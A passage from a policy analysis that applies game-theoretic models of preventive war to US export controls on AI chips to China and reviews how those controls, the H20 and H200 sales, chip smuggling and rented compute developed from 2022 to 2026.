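Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments of this sort, and that this changes the conclusion. A rising state that can see an investment will bring on a war has a strong reason not to make it. In the numbers used above, if the rising state openly prepares a jump of 0.2, it gets a war worth 3 − 1 = 2 to it. If it leaves the balance alone, it keeps 40 percent of the prize, worth 4. The threat of preventive war is credible because the shift is large relative to the cost of war, so the threat deters the investment and no war is fought. A shift of 0.04 is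 too small for the declining state to fight over, so the rising state can go ahead with it.

Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* concludes that this commitment problem never causes war when power comes from fully observable investments that take time to produce results. On this view, a preventive war requires some uncertainty about what the rival is doing. A rival that can hide its investment may hope to keep the capability secret until it is finished. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive proof of the investment.

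Even moderate suspicion can lead the declining state to attack. Let q be the probability it assigns to its rival having secretly prepared the jump of 0.2. If an offer reveals nothing about the secret, the share needed to keep the peace is 0.6 + 1.8q. When q is above roughly 22 percent, that share exceeds 1 and no offer can prevent war. The declining state would then attack even if it thought its rival was probably innocent, and an innocent rival would have to find a way to prove that it hadn't prepared the jump.

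So it matters how export controls affect secrecy. If a control limits how large a hidden jump in power could be, it makes suspicion less dangerous, because even a rival that was hiding one couldn't gain enough to be worth a war to prevent. But a control also gives the rival a reason to buy chips through intermediaries and disclose less about what it has, which makes suspicion more likely. The theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

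### Applying the model to chips

The case for the chip controls implies that the United States is the declining state, or soon would be without them. If so, controls that slow China's access to computing power mainly affect s. Their effect on the risk of war depends on how quickly China would catch up without them and on how they end.

China's own chip industry will probably catch up gradually, since a new factory takes years to build and more years to run well. A political decision to lift the controls could come overnight, though the time needed to ship the chips and put them to work would spread out the change somewhat. Lifting the controls suddenly is still more dangerous than a gradual weakening of their effect. The danger also grows with time because the October 2022 rule sets a fixed performance threshold, so each improvement in American chips increases the jump in performance China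 would gain if the rule were lifted. A government could avoid such a jump by raising the threshold in steps.

However, military power may not rise in proportion to the number of chips a country has. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the possibility that AI systems that help build better AI systems could give one country a decisive advantage very quickly. In that case, China could gain chips at a steady pace for years and then gain a great deal of power in a few months. Export controls would delay that increase in power but wouldn't make it more gradual.

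High war costs make preventive war less likely. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so c = 20 probably fits their situation better than c = 1, and the peace between them may hold with or without export controls. Some analysts fear that AI could change this by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or by perfecting missile defence. According to Rendall and his co-authors, Fearon doubts this because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would struggle to overcome. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) also judge the probability of preventive war over advanced AI to be low in absolute terms, while *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* finds the risk significant. The risk depends heavily on whether a state has less destructive options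 than all-out war, such as the sanctions and limited attacks that some models include.

Even if war is unlikely without the controls, Washington could still find them worthwhile. In the example with c = 1, the declining state's share falls from 60 to 40 percent once the shift is complete, even if nobody fights. A government may restrict chips to avoid that worse bargain, in which case it would be wrong to credit the controls with preventing a war.

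Nobody can quantify s for AI, which is a serious problem when the difference between 0.04 and 0.05 can be the difference between peace and war. Analysts can estimate how many chips a country has, but have no accepted way to convert chips into a probability of winning. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and they expect rivals to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Governments have disagreed widely even when military forces were easier to count. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his own side had an even chance of winning.

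Historical data are of limited help in testing the theory, because the s in the model is the shift in power that leaders expect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that a test needs a measure of those expectations, which can differ from the changes in power that researchers observe. The model also simplifies by treating a state as a single calculating actor. Powell shows that a faction in office may prefer war to a good settlement if winning would help it stay in office.

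It is also unclear what China could offer today in return. In the model, the two sides can divide the prize at any point, but the real disputes are over things like Taiwan and the South China Sea, which are hard to divide and may themselves be sources of military strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns believed that Stalin would use them to press for more. According to Powell, Fearon later showed that states can trade such assets peacefully if each concession changes the balance of power only a little. If one concession changes it a lot, the commitment problem returns. Powell calculates that if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, patient states are certain to fight when the chance of winning shifts by at least a quarter in one jump.

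The rising state could instead offer to limit its own growth in power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't do this more often, given that governments have accepted demilitarised zones and abandoned arms programmes to avoid being attacked. For China, the equivalent might be a ceiling on its computing power, verified by inspectors. Washington would have to trust the inspectors, and Beijing would need confidence that Washington wouldn't demand further concessions once China was weaker.

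With export controls, American officials don't have to trust China to keep a promise to limit its computing power, as long as they can withhold the chips. But China receives nothing in return for staying behind, so it has a strong reason to end its dependence on American technology as soon as it can.

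## Two arguments: denial replaces force, or denial only comes before it

Technology denial means withholding the equipment, materials or knowledge that a rival needs for a programme. Its supporters hope it can make preventive military force unnecessary, which is the replacement claim. President Woodrow Wilson made an early version of this claim after the First World War, when he called economic sanctions a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy" that would leave no need for force. According to the prelude claim, denial only postpones force, which follows once denial stops working.

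### The replacement claim

For AI chips, the replacement claim depends on six premises:

1. China can't build the most powerful AI without a great deal of compute.
2. The controls reduce how much compute it has.
3. The reduction slows the shift in power enough to remove the reason for war.
4. China doesn't find a substitute for the chips it can no longer buy.
5. China doesn't answer the controls with force.
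6. The United States and its allies can keep the controls up for as long as the danger lasts.

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, which casts doubt on controlling chips. Supporters can reply that the same discoveries help American developers, who have more chips to use them on. That reply is good if what matters is the American lead, but weak if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, as it does with a first nuclear weapon. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a country with a tenth of the necessary compute today would have enough in a little over three years, without buying another chip.

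The controls may also leak, since Chinese firms can buy chips through intermediaries or rent computing time abroad. But training a large model takes thousands of linked chips, so a few smuggled chips matter much less than a few smuggled warheads would. The claim that denial replaces force still holds if the leaks are small compared with what China would have bought legally.

Substitutes are a more serious problem, because the controls give Chinese chip designers a home market. The restrictions on chipmaking machines counter this only until China can build those machines itself, so the argument is about how many years the controls gain.

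Japan is usually cited as the warning that denial can lead to force. Many historians see the American embargo on fuel and steel as a main reason Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. However, Japan's navy was burning oil it couldn't replace, so its leaders expected to lose the ability to fight at all. Chips aren't used up like oil, so China keeps the ones it has, and the controls mostly limit how fast it can add more.

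Refusing a licence costs the US government almost nothing. The companies that lose the sales bear most of the cost, and they lobby to have the sales allowed again. Allied governments also have chip toolmakers to protect. The US decision to open the way for H200 sales suggests that the government may lose the will to maintain the controls before it loses the ability.

### Can trade restrictions slow a rival enough?

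*Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) models two states whose relative power is shifting, one of which can impose sanctions. In the model, sanctions can avert preventive war by smoothing the shift in power that would otherwise lead to it. According to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, the sanctions must reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power towards the country that imposes them.

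In the earlier numerical example, a sanction that broke the jump of 0.2 into five equal steps would be enough. But the severity of sanctions also matters. According to Peace Science Digest, weak sanctions fail to disrupt the military balance, while very severe ones can push the target to arm quickly or even to attack before the sanctions take effect. This is probably because a severe sanction puts the target in decline, which gives it its own reason to fight now instead of later. Only moderate sanctions make war less likely, and it's hard to know in advance which ones are moderate. If war comes, an analyst can always say that the sanctions were too weak or too severe.

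One historical example is the American embargo on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran had built its forces around Western weapons and couldn't get good spare parts. By the end of the war, only 12 of its original 500 helicopters were working, and it had 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the fighting began. This is good evidence that denial can weaken an army that depends on imports, but weaker evidence that it prevents war, because Iran was already fighting one and it isn't clear that the United States would otherwise have started another.

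Restricting trade can also make war more likely, because it leaves both sides with less to lose from fighting. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, use a model of trade, diplomacy and war to estimate that Ukraine's economic decoupling from Russia after 2014 reduced what Ukraine would lose in a war but made war more likely. The chip controls don't restrict most trade between the United States and China, so the overall effect is probably small. It could matter more over Taiwan, because China has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC's factories if it can't buy their best chips.

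Limited restrictions may have a further benefit if the declining state doesn't know what its rival wants. In the *Hedging for Better Bets* model, limited containment reduces what a hostile rising state can gain by pretending to cooperate, so the declining state has more reason to trust any cooperation it sees. This helps most when the declining state asks for something specific. The October 2022 rule came with no demand on China, although Beijing could still show restraint elsewhere.

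### When limited force takes the place of war

Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, makes a parallel argument about military action. Hassling is his term for low-level operations that weaken a rising rival, such as an air strike on a reactor. When the rise in power would otherwise rule out a peaceful bargain, hassling can avert a preventive war and leave both states better off than war would. Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, treats hassling as a commitment tactic. Both states would gain by giving it up for good, but they recognise that doing so might bring on a preventive war, because the rising power can't do enough to appease its rival.

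Schram's three cases are Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Israel and Syria did not fight a larger war over the reactor, but the other two cases ended in full-scale invasions, in 2003 and 2022. Limited force may have postponed both wars for years, which has some value, but the prelude claim also predicts a delay followed by war.

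Hassling requires military means, so export controls do not qualify, but Schram (2020) notes in *When Deterrence Fails* that similar results can apply to sanctions. He also shows how a state can lose by getting better at hassling. A rising state decides how much to invest in its future power without knowing how well its rival can hassle. The rival sees the investment and then accepts it, hassles or goes to war.

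In one of Schram's numerical examples, a rising state and its rival are evenly matched and the prize is worth 1. There is an 80 percent chance that the rival is good at hassling and a 20 percent chance that it is less good. At first, the rising state does best by investing little enough that neither kind of rival would go to war. Its expected payoff is about 0.40, compared with 0.36 if it invested more and risked war.

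Then the rival visibly improves, and the more capable kind improves the most. Caution is now worth only 0.17 to the rising state, because a more capable rival would undo so much of its investment. Investing heavily is worth 0.24, even though the less capable kind would respond with war. The rising state therefore invests heavily, and the chance of war rises from zero to 20 percent. Neither kind of rival gains from the improvement, since the more capable one's payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.40 and the less capable one's stays at 0.40.

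Schram calls this effect emboldening. A second effect is predictability. A rising state may hold back when it isn't sure whether it faces hassling or war, but it can invest more once it is confident the response will be hassling. He proves that, in his model, a visible improvement leaves the hassling state worse off only through one of these two effects. He also allows that a state able to wreck every programme with almost no expense or losses might discourage rivals from starting one.

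If chip controls work similarly, China might pursue AI more aggressively because it expects new restrictions at worst. This is less of a worry for AI than for nuclear weapons, since Washington had not threatened war over Chinese AI and so had little deterrence to lose.

### The prelude claim

The argument that denial leads to force has four steps:

1. Denial raises the rival's costs and strengthens its drive for self-sufficiency.
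2. The rival's success then depends on what it can make itself, which the denying state can't withhold.
3. The denying state has meanwhile declared the capability intolerable.
4. When denial fails, only force is left.

China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before October 2022, but the controls gave private companies a reason to want one too. A cloud provider in Hangzhou that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to use worse Chinese ones, whatever the government plans.

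As China makes more for itself, Washington loses information as well as leverage, because foreign suppliers know what their customers order. A chip factory is hard to hide and may need foreign parts for years, so both losses will probably be gradual and therefore less dangerous than a sudden lapse.

The step about intolerable capabilities is the weakest when the argument is applied to AI. A government that calls something intolerable and then tolerates it loses credibility, which is why it matters that American presidents have said Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. Sullivan drew no such line in his speech. He wanted as large a lead as possible, and a smaller one would not oblige anyone to go to war. That could change if a president declared that the United States would never accept Chinese artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad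 range of tasks.

If force does follow, its timing may depend on the rival's progress. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models one state that can work on nuclear weapons and another that watches with imperfect information about its efforts and progress. Unless they reach an agreement, the watching state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out. The result can be a bomb that takes the watching state by surprise, a crisis over suspected progress, or possibly a "mistaken" war.

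An adapted version of the earlier numerical example shows why denial matters to the timing of war. Let r be the probability that the rival's power jumps by 0.2 by the next period. As with a suspected secret programme, the declining state needs a share of 0.6 + 1.8r, so no offer can keep the peace once r passes about 22 percent. If r is 30 percent without denial and 10 percent with it, denial prevents the war. But the reason for war returns if the rival learns to make what it used to buy and r rises back above 22 percent.

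But r might also stay at 10 percent. The rival then has about a two in three chance of succeeding within ten periods, and the declining state never has enough reason to attack. In the model, the rival has to concede 78 percent of the prize while it is still trying, and the declining state gets only 40 percent after the rival succeeds.

Denial can also make it safer for a rival to pursue the programme. At 30 percent, pursuing it openly would provoke a war that left the rival worse off than doing nothing. At 10 percent, the rival loses nothing by trying, because the programme no longer provokes an attack. This may partly explain why Bas and Coe find that policies meant to delay nuclear programmes can encourage proliferation. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that a policy which discourages one country may encourage another,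 so a government has to consider each potential proliferator separately.

Imminent success is harder to define in AI than in a nuclear programme. A nuclear programme has to produce enriched uranium or plutonium before it can build a bomb, and inspectors know roughly how much a bomb takes. AI developers release better models every few months, and there is no agreement on which improvement would be decisive. A government that waited for a clear warning might never get one, or might see one in every new model.

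### When denial works but costs too much

In the usual version of the prelude claim, states turn to force because denial has failed. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, describes a different route to force, in which denial succeeds but becomes too expensive, a problem he calls "costly peace".

His model is based on the United States and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. In each period, the United States first decides whether to contain Iraq, using measures such as sanctions, inspections and nearby troops. It then offers a settlement or goes to war. If Iraq accepts the offer, it can still try to build nuclear weapons. Containment makes Iraq less likely to succeed and more likely to get caught. It also improves American prospects in a war, but it burdens both countries in every period it lasts.

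Coe makes four assumptions about the two countries:

- Without containment, Iraq would seek nuclear weapons and would not start a war before it had them.
- The United States would rather go to war than let Iraq pursue them freely.
- Without containment, Iraq would cheat on any deal the United States was willing to offer.
- Containment works so well that Iraq can expect no more from its nuclear efforts than it could get by fighting.

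The outcome is then either containment or war, and Coe proves that war follows if and only if containment costs more than war. Containment solves the commitment problem by making Iraq very unlikely to get the bomb, but the United States may still attack to avoid the cost of continuing it. In Coe's account, the costs of containing Iraq rose through the 1990s while the expected cost of a war fell.

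In the earlier example, each side lost 1 in a war, so war destroyed 2 in total. Denial would destroy just as much if the two countries together lost 0.2 a period forever, and if they lost more than that, war would be less destructive. If each side would lose 20 in a war, as nuclear powers might, their combined losses from denial would have to exceed 4 a period, four times the entire prize, for denial to be worse. Costly peace is therefore a plausible path from denial to war against a weak country, but a very unlikely one between the United States and China.

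Coe's argument depends on the cost that leaders expect, and they can be badly wrong. He acknowledges that after seeing what the war cost, many more people came to think that tolerating Iraq's programme would have been better. The argument also relies heavily on his assumption that the United States preferred war to toleration. Without it, a government that grew tired of paying for containment could end it without going to war.

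Coe describes war, sanctions and arms races as partial substitutes, and says war occurs only when it is the most cost-effective of the three. If he is right, denial replaces force when denial is cheap and effective, and force follows when denial becomes expensive or stops working. Both arguments would then be true, but under different conditions.

### Accepting the rival's success

The claim that denial only comes before force leaves out the possibility that the denying state decides the capability is unwelcome but bearable, and turns to deterrence, defences or negotiation instead.

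The bargaining models partly support this. In the appendix to their article, Bas and Coe prove that no war occurs in their model once the rival has nuclear weapons, because the other state offers it better terms and it accepts them. A preventive attack therefore has to come when the rival looks close to getting the weapons but does not yet have them. If denial fails suddenly or in secret, the denying state may miss that period.

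A rival's AI might be harder to accept than a rival's nuclear weapon if the first country to build AGI gains a great deal from being the only one to have it. Burdette and Demelash judge that a country is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. On that view, the danger would be greater after the United States had built AGI, if China were close behind and the United States were unwilling to let China have it too.

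### What each claim predicts

All three possibilities involve peace while denial works. They differ once the rival gets close to success.

| | Denial replaces force | Denial comes before force | The rival's success is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| While denial works | No attack | No attack | No attack |
| If the rival gets close anyway | Tighter denial stops it | The denying state attacks | Threats, but no attack |
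| How the programme ends | The rival stalls or gives it up | Force destroys or delays it | The rival succeeds |

The timing of an attack can also show which version of the prelude claim is right. If Bas and Coe are right, attacks should come when intelligence agencies believe a programme is close to success. They report that progress and intelligence estimates explain how most confrontations over nuclear programmes turned out. If Coe's costly peace is the better explanation, an attack could come when the programme is still years from success but the denying state no longer wants to pay to hold it back.

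If a government has to bomb a rival's reactor or sabotage its machinery to keep the rival from succeeding, denial alone hasn't replaced force, though limited force may have replaced a larger war. An analyst who counts such a case as a peaceful success because no invasion followed is applying a much lower standard to the claim that denial replaces force.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that denial failed. McCormack and Pascoe point out that a state may impose sanctions because it expects to lose ground, so the outcome should be compared with what would have happened without them. If a rival took 20 years to build a weapon it could otherwise have built in ten, denial still delayed it by a decade. The same comparison applies to cases that ended well. If a country gave up its programme because it had lost interest, or because an ally offered protection, its decision is poor evidence that denial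 can replace force.

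## Whether the denial has held: rules, evasion and Chinese computing power, 2022 to 2026

Chinese companies have bought, rented, smuggled and made AI chips under American controls for four years, long enough to check some of the premises behind the replacement claim. Checking them is harder because Washington tightened the rules every year until early 2025 and has since loosened some and tightened others.

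### Tightening, 2023 to January 2025

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast at both calculating and exchanging data. Nvidia kept the A100's calculation speed, slowed its data exchange to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this loophole. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the Bureau dropped the data-exchange condition and added a test of "performance density", a chip's performance score divided by the area of its silicon.

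The new test covers chips that are split to get under the limit of 4,800. Suppose a chip scores 5,600 on 800 square millimetres of silicon. If it is cut in half, each half scores only 2,800, and a buyer can wire the two back together. But each half still has a density of 7 per square millimetre, the same as the original, so both remain restricted.

The 2023 rule also required sellers to get a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, or its subsidiaries, anywhere in the world. The Bureau extended licensing to 43 countries in all, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, because it suspected that chips were reaching China through some of them. It presumed approval for most of the countries not under a US arms embargo, so licensing there mainly helped it notice unusual orders.

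In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security put high-bandwidth memory under licence. Stacks of this memory sit beside an AI processor, which sits idle if they can't feed it data quickly enough. The Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) also extended American jurisdiction over goods made abroad, and the Bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a law firm's summary, describes the measures as aimed at "delaying China's development of advanced AI" and impairing its chip industry. This is as close as the record comes to a plain statement of economic prevention, though the wording is the law firm's.

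Chip factories were another gap in the controls. In 2024 analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI processors, although Huawei had been on the Entity List for years. An intermediary had apparently placed the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires chip factories to check their customers more thoroughly. Under this rule, the Bureau presumes an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise.

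The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, went much further. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted eighteen allies and partners. Most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and China still faced denial. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

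A worldwide cap makes sense if the aim is to stop a rival from getting chips through third countries. It also restricts countries that have done nothing wrong and gives them a reason to look for other suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and nobody ever enforced it.

### The H20 and the H200

After the 2023 tightening, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It had limited computing power but fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models. The Trump administration banned it in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. The government then allowed limited sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to Alleyne (2025) in *Trump Says the US Will 'Referee' Nvidia's Chip Talks with China*. Chinese officials responded by discouraging companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns.

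Washington also retreated on a rule that applied to companies rather than particular chips. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have stopped listed firms from buying through subsidiaries. The government suspended the change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a trade truce with China, so at least one export control was open to bargaining. A year later US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls with a national security purpose were "off the table" in trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

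On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced a larger relaxation of the controls. Pillsbury, a law firm, summarises it as permission to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China for a 25 percent fee. The table shows how much this raised the performance of chips that could be sold to China, using the performance score from the October 2022 rule.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Treatment of sales to China |
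|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Banned in April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| A100 | 4,992 | Effectively banned in October 2022 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Effectively banned |

Estevez had said in 2022 that he expected to keep the threshold at 4,800. The H200 scores more than three times that.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must certify that the sale won't delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses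 the chips remotely.

The rule also caps shipments of a product to China at half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. If a seller had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 300,000 to China. The cap would stop rising once American buyers moved on to newer chips, so it allows a large one-off purchase more easily than a permanent supply.

According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. It probably chose this arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

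For months none of this produced any sales. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reported in mid-May that not one H200 had reached any of the ten approved Chinese buyers. But in its third quarter, reported on 17 November 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* quotes Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, telling analysts that the shipments had stopped and that the company's forecasts no longer included any.

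At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales comes to 80,000 H200s. If they worked together at 40 percent of full speed, they could finish a training run of 10^25 calculations in under four days. The chips are presumably spread over many buyers, but those buyers still have them now that the sales have ended. Kress gave no reason for the halt, so it isn't clear whether Washington, Beijing or Nvidia was responsible.

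### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent time on one in Malaysia, with only data crossing the border. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which went on public display on 16 November, is meant to stop this. It uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order requires the new term. The term doesn't limit the rule to superintelligent systems.

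The central provision requires a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million points of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The points are the scores in the table, added up across chips. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s, are enough to exceed the limit. Sites that share their work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

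At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 calculations. A Chinese company that stays under the limit can therefore run models and train modest ones, but it would train anything near the frontier very slowly. Computing power used only for shopping or social media recommendations doesn't count, provided the parties report it.

Enforcement depends on sellers. Nvidia, or a company that builds servers with its chips, must now obtain evidence of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre won't supply the information, the Bureau will presume the seller knew about the forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can also fall under the rule if their owner later rents them to Chinese firms. Data centres that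 were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Bureau sees an unusual risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to treat an advanced design as unrestricted, and it formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule.

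The rule still leaves ways around it. The Bureau will consider applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so the rule's effect will depend as much on how many licences the Bureau approves as on the text. National Law Review also notes that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because installing a chip there isn't an export. This gap may be tolerable, since the US government can inspect those data centres and cut off their customers.

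The legal basis is less secure. The Bureau claims that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main user of a foreign data centre, and it invites companies that thought otherwise to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier advice from the Bureau that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which is odd if it already had that authority. If a court struck the rule down, Chinese companies could immediately rent at full scale again, provided they could find available chips.

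### The meeting in Shenzhen

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips. The two governments agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures before the meeting, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and China's hold over rare earths gives it an obvious way to retaliate.

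None of this visibly changed the controls. Holland & Knight still described the new rule as in force on 1 December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, reported that the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami that month.

Trump told Fox News that the United States might let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

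### What the sales say about motive

That remark amounts to a return to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest family, Rubin. The January 2026 rule has a similarly modest aim, which is to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". With that aim, the US government still wants to be ahead of China but is no longer trying to be as far ahead as it can.

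The H200 decision is hard to explain if the government wanted the largest possible lead. Revenue can't have been the main reason for it. If the levy applied to all $2.4 billion of sales, it raised $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour.

A better argument for selling the chips than the levy is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said he wanted that technology to be "the global standard". Chinese programmers who write for Nvidia's chips use its CUDA software, and moving their work to Huawei's chips takes time and money. As long as they stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers to learn from and less revenue for its next design, while Nvidia has more revenue for its own. On this view, selling chips two generations old does the United States little harm and lets Washington cut off supply later, which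 it couldn't do under a complete ban.

The effect of selling chips to China depends largely on whether the sales take customers away from Huawei. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, which seems likely while factory capacity and memory supply limit its output, each H200 sold adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's revenue. Chinese officials can also end the dependence on American chips whenever they choose, and they discouraged purchases of the H20 within weeks of its return. The leverage from that dependence is of little use if the US government never intends to use it, and Chinese companies have every reason to prepare if it does.

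The sellers' argument, like the case for the controls, depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives soon, the H200s China already has will matter more than its programmers' habits. The longer it takes, the stronger the sellers' case becomes, because a Chinese industry sheltered by American export controls could eventually supply the rest of the world as well.

Divisions within the government probably explain the record better than any single strategy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China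 policy in the Biden White House, believes the immediate cause was the controversy that had just forced Huang to resign.

The preventive-war reading fits the years from 2022 to 2024 much better than the years that followed. The bargaining models assume that a state is a single actor with a settled view of the future, but in 2026 parts of the American government were letting China buy chips while others were trying to stop it from renting them.

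### Smuggled chips

Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Smuggling would supply one large cluster at the low end of that range and be a major source of Chinese compute at the high end.

The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and that Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. The Information alleged, in a headline that ran with its *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote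 Access Rule*, that those ties enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China.

These are allegations. Even if the $7 billion figure is right, it may include both smuggling and sales to data centres abroad that rented to Chinese customers, a practice most companies thought was lawful at the time. If all of it had been smuggling, it would be nearly three times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter before the halt.

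One study infers from the published weights of Chinese models that their developers used Blackwell chips, which Washington has never approved for sale to China. The general idea is reasonable, because chip generations differ in the number formats they handle directly, so a developer's choice of format may reflect the hardware it had. Blackwell chips, for example, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, unlike Hopper chips. But a developer can imitate a newer format on older chips, or choose it because its customers have the newer ones. Weights don't record where the chips were, so a model trained on smuggled Blackwells in Shanghai could look exactly like one trained on rented Blackwells in Johor. They are also little help in estimating how many chips were involved.

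### Rented and home-made compute

Rented compute may have been a larger leak than smuggling, because companies could use it openly and plan around it. Its scale is as uncertain as that of smuggling. Import figures show how many chips entered Malaysia, but not how much Chinese customers used them, since the same data centre might serve both a Chinese laboratory and an Australian bank. The November rule should produce better figures, because data centres that want more chips will have to account for their customers.

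Of China's sources of AI computing power, Washington can do least about Chinese-made chips. The Korea Times cites a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, that Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 percent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the paper that Beijing has grown more confident about making its own chips, which might be why Xi no longer presses American presidents about the controls.

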